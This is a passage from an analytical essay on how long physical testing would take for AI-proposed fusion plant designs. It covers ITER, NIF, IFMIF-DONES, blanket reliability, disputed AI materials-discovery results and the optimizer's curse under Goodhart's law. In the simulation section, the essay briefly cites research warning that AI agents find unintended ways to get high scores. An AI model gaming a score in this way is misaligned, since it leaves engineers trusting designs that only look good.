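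Some of the delay came from manufacturing and assembly. Slides by Alain Becoulet of ITER describe sections of the vacuum vessel whose edges did not fit well enough to weld in place, and cooling pipes that leaked because of stress corrosion. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* adds that the French nuclear regulator briefly stopped assembly in 2022 over radiation shielding. These problems had little to do with plasma physics, and the builders of an AI-proposed plant could face them even if the design were perfect. In November 2025, however, ITER reported that it was slightly ahead of the new schedule and spending less than planned.

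Commonwealth Fusion Systems is trying to answer much the same question with SPARC, a smaller tokamak with stronger magnets. The company started building it in 2021, at first aiming for 2025, and now expects a first plasma in 2027. According to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*, its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, says that a digital twin of SPARC will compress years of manual experiments into weeks of simulation. The twin could help the company use its time on SPARC well, but it doesn't remove the need to build the machine.

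### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is an example of a machine testing a simulation's predictions for the first time. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began building it in 1997 and finished in 2009, at a cost of about $3.5 billion. NIF fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium about two millimetres across. The goal was ignition, which the laboratory now defines as getting more energy out of the fuel than the lasers deliver to the target.

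Computer codes predicted that the capsule would ignite, but the first campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition. Its best shots had released only a few kilojoules from laser pulses of well over a thousand kilojoules. The pressure at the centre of the fuel was two to three times too low. Capsules imploded less evenly than in the simulations, and more of the shell mixed into the fuel and cooled it. Part of the trouble came from seemingly minor details, such as the very thin plastic membrane that held the capsule in place.

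Physicists then changed the laser pulse to make the implosion more stable, although this compressed the fuel less. Over the next several years they also improved the capsules and the can. A shot in August 2021 released about 1.35 megajoules, but attempts to repeat it produced at most around half as much. On 5 December 2022, a shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy.

The simulation codes were still useful after 2012. Livermore researchers later reported that a model based on simulations and corrected with data from earlier shots had put the chance of ignition in December 2022 above 70%. The simulations were much better at predicting the effect of small changes to recent experiments than the first results from a new machine. An AI-proposed plant that has only done well in a simulator is like NIF's capsule before the first campaign, when its predicted performance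 had not yet been tested.

NIF also had advantages that a fusion plant would lack. A failed shot destroyed only a small target, and the physicists had many instruments and a good deal of theory to help them work out what went wrong. They still needed ten years after the first campaign, while testing only the fuel. NIF has no blanket, and its lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot.

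### Materials

Physicists have proposed strong sources of fusion-like neutrons since the early 1980s. Only one of these proposals, IFMIF-DONES, near Granada in Spain, has reached the engineering design stage, according to *DONES performance, experimental capabilities and perspectives* (Ibarra, Królas and colleagues, 2025). Its accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei at a fast-flowing curtain of liquid lithium 25 millimetres thick. The collisions will release neutrons that hit samples just behind the lithium.

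Fusion for Energy's *Multilateral International DONES Agreement* (2026) puts construction at €694 million in 2021 prices, consistent with press reports of up to €700 million. Commissioning all the systems together would take five years and cost another €55 million, and each year of operation would cost about €59 million. Over 20 years of experiments, the total would be about €1.9 billion, most of it for operation. If the partners spread the construction and commissioning costs evenly over those years, a two-year experiment would cost about €190 million.

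IFMIF-DONES is due to start operating in 2034, according to slides from the Spanish consortium responsible for it (IFMIF-DONES, 2023). Ibarra and colleagues likewise expect to install components from 2029 and reach full power in 2034. El Español's *Ferrovial, FCC y Añil construirán el primer centro de experimentación de fusión* gives the end of 2029 as the start of operation, but Moisés Weber, the consortium's director, told Europa Press that the building should be ready to receive its components by then.

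That schedule leaves little room for delay. Ibarra and colleagues assumed that work on the main building would start in 2025, but it began in August 2026, according to Europa Press. In late September, workers were still preparing the ground. If the building is ready at the end of 2029 and commissioning begins immediately, the five years of commissioning would last until the end of 2034. The agreement includes an estimate of about €48 million for a two-year delay in commissioning, so the partners have at least considered a start in 2036. In July 2026, IFMIF-DONES said the programme was on schedule.

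At full power the facility should deliver 12 to 25 displacements per atom (dpa) per year of continuous operation, depending on how tightly operators focus the beam. They hope to run it 70% of the time, which would give about 8 to 18 dpa per calendar year. The project requires 20 dpa in less than two and a half years for 0.3 litres of samples (slightly less than a can of soft drink), and 50 dpa in less than three years for 0.1 litres.

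So the facility would not age steel much faster than a power plant would, but researchers could get the results without building a power plant first. Steel in most of the test volume would also gain about the right amount of helium, with 12 to 15 atoms per million for each dpa, compared with an expected 11 to 14 in a demonstration plant. But tungsten in the central positions would produce four to five times too much gas.

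Proton beams are a quicker option for some questions. MIT's Schmidt Laboratory for Materials in Nuclear Technologies, announced in 2025, uses a cyclotron to bombard samples with protons. Ibarra and colleagues note that protons of 20 to 30 million electronvolts can produce the right ratio of helium to damage and penetrate further than heavy ions. The affected layer is still thin, so they see such beams mainly as a way to choose which materials to test in a neutron source.

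### Blankets

No one has tested a fusion blanket at full scale, according to Tomorrow's World Today. The US Department of Energy has given Idaho National Laboratory initial funding to design a Blanket Component Test Facility, which General Atomics would host in California. Engineers would use it to test whether blanket fluids can withstand intense heat and mechanical stress, and whether fuel can be extracted safely at power-plant levels. The partners still need approval for full construction, so the facility has no firm opening date.

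It would match the test facility without radiation that Kessel wanted before a pilot plant. Engineers could add neutrons at IFMIF-DONES, but only for a small piece of a blanket, because the space across the beam is a few hundred square centimetres. That is enough for one of the repeating units in most current designs. IFMIF-DONES also has no magnetic field around the samples, so liquid metal would flow differently there than in a tokamak. ITER will have a magnetic field, a burning plasma and some small test blankets, but Ibarra and colleagues expect those blankets to receive a fairly low neutron dose.

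Some faults in an unusual cooling channel might therefore still appear first in an integrated prototype.

### Whole plants

Only a pilot plant can test a complete design. Commonwealth Fusion Systems hopes to have ARC running in the early 2030s, while the consortium's 2023 slides show Europe's demonstration plant, DEMO, in 2050. If the companies keep to their dates, they will finish their plants before IFMIF-DONES has produced much data. They would then learn about neutron damage partly from their plants' own walls and blankets, and would have to replace these parts when they wear out.

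Private companies miss dates too. In 2021 the American company Helion said that in 2024 its seventh prototype, Polaris, would produce more electricity than it used. Polaris did not start operating until the end of that year. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* reports that in February 2026 Helion announced it had measured fusion of deuterium and tritium and reached a plasma temperature of 150 million degrees. This was progress, and a first for a private company, but it was not the net electricity Helion had promised. Helion has also promised to supply Microsoft with electricity from a power plant in 2028, which leaves it little time to apply what it learns from Polaris.

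The table gives the position as of October 2026. "Not public" means that the company has not published a figure for the machine alone.

| Facility | What it tests | Cost | Construction began | First promised date | Current date or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Plasma | About $32.4 billion | 2010 | 2016 | Research in 2034, deuterium and tritium in 2039 |
| SPARC | Plasma | Not public | 2021 | 2025 | First plasma in 2027 |
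| NIF | Ignition of the fuel | About $3.5 billion | 1997 | Ignition by 2012 | Ignition in December 2022 |
| IFMIF-DONES | Materials | €694 million, then €59 million a year | Main building in August 2026 | 2034, in the 2023 plan | 2034 |
| US Blanket Component Test Facility | Blanket without neutrons | Not set | Awaiting approval | None | None |
| Polaris | Net electricity | Not public | 2021 | 2024 | Fusion of deuterium and tritium by February 2026 |
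| ARC | Whole plant | Not public | Planned | Early 2030s | Early 2030s |

Helion's delay is much shorter than ITER's, and smaller machines seem to be quicker to build and fix. But neutron data still takes a long time to get, and a company that doesn't want to wait for it has to go ahead without it.

### Reliability growth

Mohamed Abdou, the UCLA engineer who led the blanket reviews described earlier, has argued for decades that a blanket still needs years of development after it first works. Early versions will probably fail often. Engineers then have to find the cause of each failure, change the design and run it again, a process called reliability growth.

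Blankets need to be unusually reliable because they are hard to repair. They sit inside the vacuum vessel, where no spare can take over from a leaking module. To replace a module, operators have to shut the plant down, let it cool, and use remote-controlled machines to cut the pipes, remove the radioactive module and weld in a new one.

If a blanket has N modules, each runs for an average time M between failures, and each repair takes a time R, then the fraction of the time that the plant can run is

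1 / (1 + N × R / M)

Suppose a blanket has 100 modules that average ten years between failures, so that one fails about every five weeks. Counting only stops caused by the blanket, the plant would run 55% of the time if each repair took one month, and 29% of the time if each took three. For the plant to run 90% of the time with one-month repairs, each module would have to average 75 years between failures.

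The time needed to reach such figures depends on how well engineers remove the causes of failure. In the early 1960s James Duane of General Electric noticed that the average time between failures for several kinds of equipment rose as a power of the total testing time, T:

M = M₁ × T^α

Here M₁ is the average time between failures after one module-year of testing. The exponent α is higher when engineers are better at finding and fixing faults, and is typically between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose a new blanket module averages six months between failures after the first module-year. The table shows how much testing it would need to reach an average of ten years.

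| α | Testing needed (module-years) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.4 | About 1,800 |
| 0.3 | About 22,000 |

Even in the best of these cases, a machine testing 20 modules at once would have to run for 20 years. About 80 failures would occur, and if each one stopped the machine for a month, repairs would add almost seven years. The resulting module would be good enough for a plant that runs 55% of the time.

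Duane's formula describes a pattern in past equipment, and blankets might not follow it. The testing time also depends heavily on how reliable the module is at the start. If it averaged two years between failures after the first module-year, it would need only 25 module-years of testing at an α of 0.5. An AI that proposed a much more reliable first version could therefore save decades, but people would still have to confirm its reliability. As calculated earlier, showing an average of ten years between failures takes 30 failure-free device-years. If engineers could not understand the failures well enough to fix them, α would fall and the AI's help would be worth less.

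Engineers can fix some faults, such as leaking joints, on a rig without neutrons. Others appear only in a realistic neutron environment, where the structure heats from within while it accumulates damage, helium and tritium. Each new version has to start again from zero dose. If a weld fails at 30 dpa in a machine that delivers 15 dpa a year, engineers need two years to find out whether a new weld lasts longer, even if they designed and made it in a day. This is the main reason Abdou wants a dedicated plasma device for testing blankets before anyone builds a full demonstration plant.

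### A timeline for one new blanket

Suppose an AI proposes a new blanket at the end of 2026. We can estimate how long testing it would take from Ibarra and colleagues' draft programme for roughly the first ten years at IFMIF-DONES. The programme starts with a short campaign on ITER materials, followed by two years of irradiation and two years of examination for the leading steels. Testing a blanket section would take another two years of each. Examination takes so long because technicians must dismantle a radioactive test module and distribute the samples to several laboratories.

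The table assumes that IFMIF-DONES reaches full power at the end of 2034, that the US blanket facility opens by 2031, and that a burning plasma is available in 2041. Durations marked with an asterisk are guesses.

| Step | Dates | Can it overlap with other steps? | What carries over to the next design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of flow, heat and corrosion | 2027–2029* | Yes, while IFMIF-DONES is under construction | Data on materials, and on flow in similar channels |
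| Full-size component test without neutrons | 2031–2033* | Yes, for the same reason | The test rig and procedures, but little about a new shape |
| Irradiation of the steel | 2035–2036 | Not with another experiment in the strongest part of the beam | All of it, for the same steel at the same temperatures |
| Examination of the steel | 2037–2038 | Yes, with the next irradiation | The same |
| Irradiation of a blanket section | 2037–2038 | Yes, with examination of the steel | Tritium release from the same breeding material, and the life of similar joints |
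| Examination of the section | 2039–2040 | Yes, with preparations for the integrated test | The same |
| Integrated test in a burning plasma | 2041–2045* | No | Failure records for parts that both designs use |

The whole sequence takes 19 years, including an eight-year wait for IFMIF-DONES. Engineers can use most of that wait for tests without neutrons. Starting the blanket section's irradiation before the steel results are in saves two years, but if the steel performs poorly, the team will have wasted a place in the beam worth almost €200 million.

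Several things could make the sequence longer. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that giving 500 cubic centimetres of samples at least 20 dpa would take two years at full power. If the facility runs 70% of the time, that is nearly three calendar years, so the two irradiations would together add almost two years. The facility for examining samples is also at an early stage of design, according to *Early Neutron Source IFMIF-DONES* (Jimenez-Rey, Ibarra and colleagues, 2025). And 20 dpa would cover only a demonstration plant's first phase of operation. A test to 50 dpa, for the second phase, would take four years of irradiation and two of examination.

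The blanket might not get a place in the beam. Ibarra and colleagues list a blanket test as only one option for the third campaign, alongside more detailed tests of steel, and the blanket they have in mind is the one Europe selects for its own demonstration plant. Partners receive experimental time in proportion to what they contribute, and the steering committee and the Spanish host must both approve the programme. They would have to decide early, because designing and building a test module and preparing its safety documents takes a few years. For an irradiation starting in 2037, engineers would probably have to fix the blanket's design by about 2034, and any improvement the AI proposed after that would have to wait for a later campaign.

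A second blanket could take less time. The agreement requires partners to put their results into common databases, so a team using the same steel could skip the first irradiation and examination. If the new blanket differed only in its cooling channels, the team would still need new flow tests, four years of testing a blanket section at IFMIF-DONES, and an integrated test. A new steel would also require the materials campaign. People could save years by asking the AI to use only materials that researchers have already irradiated, even if a new alloy looks better in simulation.

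## Can testing keep pace with AI design?

The 19-year timeline for a new blanket starts with a finished design, so a faster designer would not shorten it. But a faster designer could produce far more designs than anyone can test.

If testing capacity stays fixed, the share of designs that engineers can test falls as more designs arrive. If IFMIF-DONES irradiated one blanket section every two years, engineers could test 0.5% of designs when 100 arrive each year, and 0.05% when 1,000 do. They would test the same number of blanket sections in both cases, so the falling share isn't a loss in itself. It matters if they choose the wrong designs to test, or if a growing queue leads them to build untested designs.

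The time for one round of design and testing follows a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If design takes a fraction f of the round and AI makes it s times faster, the whole round becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If design takes one year of a ten-year round, even designing instantly would shorten the round only to nine years. Halving the time for building and testing would shorten it to five and a half years.

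AI could save more time by reducing the number of rounds than by speeding up design. Three ten-year rounds take 30 years, or 27 if design is instantaneous. If the AI's designs were also good enough to succeed in two rounds, the total would fall to 18. So the proportion of designs that work probably matters more than how fast AI produces them. Materials science has some of the best data on this proportion, because researchers there have counted both predictions and tests.

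### Predicted crystals and real ones

GNoME is a set of neural networks from Google DeepMind that predict whether a crystal would be stable, meaning its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by altering known crystals. They filtered these with the networks, then calculated the energy of the most promising ones with a standard quantum-mechanical method. After six rounds of retraining on the results, they had 381,000 new stable crystals, compared with 48,000 from all earlier work.

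By the end, more than 80% of the structures that the networks selected passed the energy calculation, but this rate measures agreement between two computer models. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the 381,000 predicted crystals, or about 0.2%. They were not testing GNoME, and nobody counted failed attempts to make the other crystals. The 736 matches therefore show that some predictions were right, but not what proportion.

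A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, set out to make predicted compounds. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* describes how it takes recipes from published literature, prepares powders with robots, interprets the measurements with machine learning and uses the results to choose what to try next. In 17 days in 2023 it attempted 58 compounds, and its developers reported making 41, all of them new. At that rate, one such laboratory would still need about 300 years to attempt all of GNoME's stable crystals.

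Other chemists soon disputed the 41 successes. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds were new, as Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) recount in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal. In about two thirds of the reported compounds, Leeman and colleagues thought it more likely that two elements shared positions at random, which would make these compounds known materials. Most of the others had also appeared in earlier literature.

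A-Lab's robots made samples much faster than chemists could agree on what the samples were. After the laboratory's developers re-analysed the data by hand, *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) confirmed 36 of 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. It also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The two sides still disagree about what counts as a success, because the corrected figure includes partly disordered versions of the predicted compounds. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues, 2026) still credits the laboratory with the original figure of 41 compounds in 17 days.

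Di Gianluca and colleagues then ran their own test with a stricter definition of success. They chose 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable, melted the ingredients together in an electric arc, and examined the products with X-rays. Only three formed the predicted structure and had never been reported before. Three others were known compounds that the team's database searches had missed.

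They compare this with other attempts to make predicted compounds:

| Attempt | Compounds tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 new compounds, as predicted |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | None formed |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 formed, but 6 were already known |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 formed, by the developers' own definition |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 3 new compounds, as predicted |

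The most successful group had restricted itself to one chemical family. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that it may have done so well because chemists already have good intuitions about which compounds in that family are stable. If so, a team that understands its subject wastes fewer tests on designs that will fail. A team choosing among designs it does not understand would have less of this advantage.

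Di Gianluca and colleagues used a computer model to estimate the chance that the elements in each compound would mix at random. At least 14 of the 34 compounds had a chance above 50%, and none of those formed the predicted structure, so skipping them would not have lost any successes. But some compounds with a 1% chance of disorder also failed, for other reasons, so the model could shorten the list of compounds to test but not replace the experiments.

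### Faster laboratories

Robots have greatly increased the number of small experiments a laboratory can run. According to *Infrastructure First* (2026), a chemist working by hand rarely completes more than about ten reactions a day, while one automated system can make up to 6,048 thin films a day. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* reports that another line makes and tests an estimated 216 thin-film devices per workday. These are different tasks, so comparing the figures gives only a rough idea of the speedup.

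Proposing materials has become faster still. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) asked a commercial AI agent for a solar cell material that was cheap, non-toxic, untried and possible to make. The agent could search a database that includes more than 400 million candidate structures. In 4 minutes and 20 seconds, it rejected its first choice, which would probably have formed a disordered mixture, and wrote a synthesis plan for another. Pires and colleagues note that checking a synthesis requires a laboratory and often weeks of work. If one check took four weeks, a single agent running continuously could make about 9,000 more proposals in that time.

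A campaign to find new solid materials for batteries shows how few of an agent's proposals may succeed. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), language models chose lithium compounds for robots to make and measure. A sample counted as a success if it conducted lithium ions well and was mostly the intended type of crystal. One of the first 75 samples that the agents proposed succeeded (1.33%), compared with four of the last 75 (5.33%). If the underlying success rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 37% of the time. The robots tested all of these samples, so the quality of the proposals limited the number of successes.

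An agent can also help by choosing the order of tests. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) let an agent control an instrument that measures the products of chemical reactions, within limits that people set, to find the best oxidant for making a dye. They later replayed the stored data and let the agent decide which samples to measure. It reached the highest-yielding sample at about its seventh measurement, while random order took 14.5 on average. Each measurement took as long as before, but the agent needed about half as many. The replay covered a single campaign in which each sample gave a quick, clear result, and tests of fusion components would seldom do that.

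Test counts can mislead if nobody checks the tests. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, because a laboratory can run more experiments without producing better evidence. The dispute over A-Lab was about how many attempts had become confirmed claims.

### Fewer and cheaper tests

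In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) distinguish two bottlenecks. An automated laboratory may run too many rounds of uninformative experiments, or each round may cost too much. For the first, they propose an agent that suggests experiments based on published knowledge and earlier results, and removes those the laboratory could not carry out.

For the second, they propose a surrogate model that predicts the result of an expensive measurement from a cheap one. For example, the model could estimate a metal's strength from its hardness, which is quick to measure. The agent accepts the prediction if the model's uncertainty is low and orders the expensive measurement if it is high.

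Suppose the quick test takes one day and the slow one takes ten, and the model's confidence is high enough to skip the slow test for 70% of samples. The average time per sample is then 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 days, so the laboratory can evaluate two and a half times as many samples as it could by giving every one the slow test.

Hur and Lee have no results yet. Their paper is a workshop proposal, and they are still building the metal-printing laboratory it describes and planning comparisons with other methods. They describe a case in which the rule could fail. Hidden pores can make printed metal break early, and a hardness test does not detect them. A model trained only on sound samples could be very confident in a wrong prediction of a porous sample's strength. Its stated uncertainty covers the kinds of variation in its training data, and a new design may vary in other ways. A laboratory could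 guard against this by also sending a random selection of the confident cases for the expensive test.

Hur and Lee's solution to the first bottleneck depends on an agent that learns from results, and not all agents do. They cite a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues, who shuffled the experimental results they gave to language-model agents. The agents often chose the same next experiments anyway, and more tests would not help an agent that does this.

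### Simulation before building

If engineers can't test every design, they can use simulation to remove the worst ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 designs are good, and a simulator passes nine of those ten along with 5% of the bad ones. About 59 designs pass, and nine of them are good. Engineers would then need about seven physical tests for each good design, instead of 100.

Designs will still pass simulated tests if the simulator doesn't model their flaws, and a search for high-scoring designs may even favour them. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents are particularly good at finding unintended ways to get a high score. They conclude that scientists should use simulations and digital twins as filters, but not as equal replacements for experiments.

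Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects its digital twin of SPARC to do years of manual experiments in weeks. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory is developing STELLAR-AI, a computing platform that uses AI to speed up fusion simulation and design. Neither project appears to have published a test that compares its predictions with measurements taken later from a new machine.

For the SPARC twin, such a test is impossible until the machine has its first plasma. Until then, the company cannot use the twin to determine, for example, whether SPARC has enough heating to reach high-confinement mode, because the existing formulas disagree. Simulating a start-up a thousand times with each formula will not show which one is right, but a few weeks of real operation might.

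STELLAR-AI's speed will be easier to check than its accuracy. Physicists can simulate the same stellarator with a fast AI model and a slow, established code, then compare the answers. If the answers agree, the fast model is a good copy of the code, including any errors in the code. Established codes wrongly predicted early ignition at the National Ignition Facility, and a perfect copy of them would have made the same wrong prediction.

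Both projects could still be valuable. Measurements from SPARC may improve its twin, just as data from earlier shots improved forecasts at the National Ignition Facility. The twin would then save operating time on a machine that already exists, a more modest benefit than replacing years of experiments.

### Predicting a prototype's results

Yong and Camburn (2026), in *Predictive Prototyping*, asked whether a chatbot could predict what a team would learn by building something. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, alone and with access to more than 20,000 projects from Instructables, a website where people describe things they have made. They tested it on 12 designs, including an emergency light, a ventilator, a go-kart and a model rocket. The model had to predict each design's cost and one measure of performance, such as a go-kart's top speed, from a picture and a short description. They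 asked it 30 times per design and put the same questions to 30 designers and engineers.

The table gives the typical error of a single answer, as a percentage of the true value.

| | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the project database | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-4o alone | 58% | 109% |
| One person | 194% | 385% |

People did better than the chatbot at predicting problems that users would have, scoring 81 to its 72 on a scale of similarity to the problems in the original project documents. Some of them thought the model rocket was a real space rocket, which partly explains their poor estimates of performance.

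Averaging the 30 answers seemed to reduce the error further, to 12% for cost and 22% for performance. But Yong and Camburn calculated these figures with a different measure of error, which can never exceed the one they used for single answers. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change of measure.

The true values came from published descriptions of finished projects, some of them in online design collections. If any of the 12 designs were also in the Instructables database, the model could have looked up the answer. Yong and Camburn also counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 50% of the true value. By that standard, a prediction of four years for a blanket that lasted three would be accurate.

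The team did test one prediction on a new design. The chatbot suggested adding internal fins to a hairdryer nozzle and forecast 10 to 15% more airflow and 6 to 12% less noise. The team built the nozzle and measured 10% more airflow and 3% less noise. The test showed that the chatbot had predicted the direction of both changes correctly but overestimated the noise reduction.

Newer models would probably make better predictions, but the lack of data is a larger difficulty for fusion. The best results came from a model that could consult thousands of similar projects, and there are no records of full-scale fusion blankets. Yong and Camburn expect less success with complex systems such as satellites and rocket thrusters, for which little public data exists. They also did no reliability testing, so their results don't cover late failures.

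### Tests that take as long as they take

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to speed up some fields much more than others, because fields differ in how long it takes and how much it costs to check ideas. A computer can quickly check a formal mathematical proof. Genome sequencing used to be slow and expensive, but its cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude. The inflation-adjusted cost per approved drug, however, has roughly doubled every nine years. Drug trials need volunteers, and a treatment for a chronic disease may need years of monitoring. A plant breeder has to wait for the growing season, and a particle physicist for time on a very expensive machine.

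Fusion includes tests at both ends of this range:

| Test | What mainly limits its speed | Prospects for going faster |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a crystal's energy | Computing | Already much faster with AI |
| Making and measuring small samples | Handling, and heating time | Robots have sped up the handling |
| Testing coolant flow in a component | Building the rig | Several rigs can run at once |
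| Running a plasma | Access to a large machine | Simulation can help choose the runs |
| Irradiating steel with fusion neutrons | The strength of the source | Poor without a stronger source |
| Examining irradiated steel | Handling radioactive samples | Robots might help |
| Showing that a component is reliable | Operating time | More copies help, except with late failures |

Some steps take a fixed time even for small samples. Di Gianluca and colleagues heated their three new compounds at 1,000 °C for a week, because atoms need time to move into place. A laboratory with 50 furnaces could treat 50 samples at once, but each would still take a week.

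The same applies to a neutron beam. Many small pieces of steel can share the space behind the IFMIF-DONES target, but a blanket section takes up much more of it, so testing many new alloys is less of a problem than testing many new blankets.

Examination is probably the best stage of the blanket timeline to shorten, because most of the time is spent handling samples, not waiting for a physical process. If robots cut each two-year examination to six months, engineers would have the results from the blanket section in mid-2039 instead of at the end of 2040. They would still have to wait until 2041 for a burning plasma in which to test the whole blanket.

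## What happens when many designs compete for a few tests?

An AI can propose far more designs than engineers can build, so people will have to do most of the choosing before any hardware exists. A team might ask for thousands of blanket designs, score them all in a simulator, and build only the few with the best scores.

The more designs compete, the more likely it is that an inadequate one will pass by luck. A design that just misses its reliability requirement has about a 5% chance of passing the usual zero-failure test. If 100 such designs take the test, about five will pass on average, and there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. Those that pass will have the same test record as designs that meet the requirement.

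### The best of 10,000

Suppose a simulator scores 10,000 of the AI's designs, and each score is the design's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score is on average about 3.85 × 1.41 = 5.4.

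Quality and error contribute equally to the scores, so on average about 2.7 of the winning score comes from the design's true quality and the other 2.7 from luck. The best of the 10,000 designs has a true quality of about 3.85, but the team can't tell which one it is.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each option's value has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate by that amount.

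The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often. But it shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the paper's simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the chance of choosing the best option is 73%.

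Searching still helps in this example, since a quality of 2.7 is far above average, but it is dangerous to take the score of 5.4 at face value. If a blanket needs a quality of 4 to be safe, a design that scores 5.4 has only about a 3% chance of being good enough, even though its score is well above 4.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment they call "disciplined skepticism". The team multiplies each score by the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true quality. Here that share is one half, so a score of 5.4 becomes 2.7.

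### Rare, large errors

A normal distribution produces very few extreme errors, but simulators can have bugs. Suppose one design in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 10 to its score. The table shows what the team gets if it always builds the highest-scoring design.

| Designs searched | Best score without the bug | True quality of the winner without the bug | True quality of the winner with the bug |
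|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

With the bug, the team does better by searching 100 designs than by searching 10,000. About ten of the 10,000 designs trigger the bug, and the winner is almost certainly one of them, so the team has effectively chosen the best of only ten designs.

An even larger search would slowly improve the result, because this bug always adds the same amount. Other errors can keep growing with the search if their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer only slowly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as a team keeps raising the score it requires, the expected quality of the designs that qualify falls back towards the average of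 all designs, and the search achieves nothing. They also proved that expected quality keeps rising if the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a rule of thumb for how selective a team can afford to be when large errors are common. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality across all designs, selecting a smaller fraction than

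√(1/ρ² − 1)

can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the team should not go beyond roughly the top half, and with 0.99 it should not go beyond the top 14%. Picking the best of 10,000 would require a correlation of about 0.999999995. For normal errors, their corresponding formula allows a team with a correlation of 0.99 to select about one design in 50 billion.

Two simulators with the same overall accuracy can differ enormously in how much searching they can support. To judge how far it can rely on its simulator, a team needs to know how large the worst errors are, and those are hard to find by checking a few dozen designs. Kwa and colleagues studied models that score the answers of AI systems and found mostly light tails, meaning that extreme values were rare, but this is weak evidence about simulators of plasma or flowing metal.

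### Designs that the simulator handles badly

These calculations assume that a design's error is unrelated to what kind of design it is. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier explanation of the same mathematics, finds this implausible. People choose a measure because it works in ordinary cases, and in unusual cases it may have no connection with what they want.

Suppose 9,900 of the AI's designs resemble blankets that people have tested, and the simulator's error for these has a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 100 are strange, and the error for them has a standard deviation of 3. True quality varies equally in both groups. The highest-scoring familiar design will have a score of about 4.3 and a true quality of about 3.4. The highest-scoring strange design will have a score of about 7.9 and a true quality of about 0.8. A team that chooses by score will almost always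 build a strange design, although only 1% of the designs are strange.

The designs that people understand least are probably also the ones that simulators model least accurately, so a search for high scores will tend to select them. I think this is the most worrying version of the optimizer's curse for AI-proposed designs.

The Bayesian adjustment can solve this if the team knows both error sizes. The team would multiply the familiar scores by 0.8 and the strange ones by 0.1, and would then choose the familiar design. But someone has to build and test some strange designs to estimate their error. If errors are widest for the worst designs, harder selection can lead to worse and worse choices even when the errors average zero, as in a case El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct.

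### Why tests and their purposes come apart

"When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" is a common statement of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. When engineers select designs by a test score and the score stops tracking what they wanted, that is a Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds:

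- Regressional: the score contains random error, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors. This is the optimizer's curse.
- Extremal: the score tracks quality among ordinary designs, but extreme scores occur where that relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- Causal: someone acts on the system in a way that changes the relationship. A developer might use a map of wind speeds to place windmills, but a large number of windmills would slow the wind.
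- Adversarial: someone else with different goals responds to the measure, as when people supposedly bred cobras in colonial India to collect a bounty on dead ones.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, since a design's behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

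### Surrogate models

Surrogate models, the fast approximations that engineers use to score designs, are prone to the extremal kind. Suppose faster coolant removes more heat but also increases corrosion, and the net benefit of raising the speed by an amount x is

x − 0.1x³

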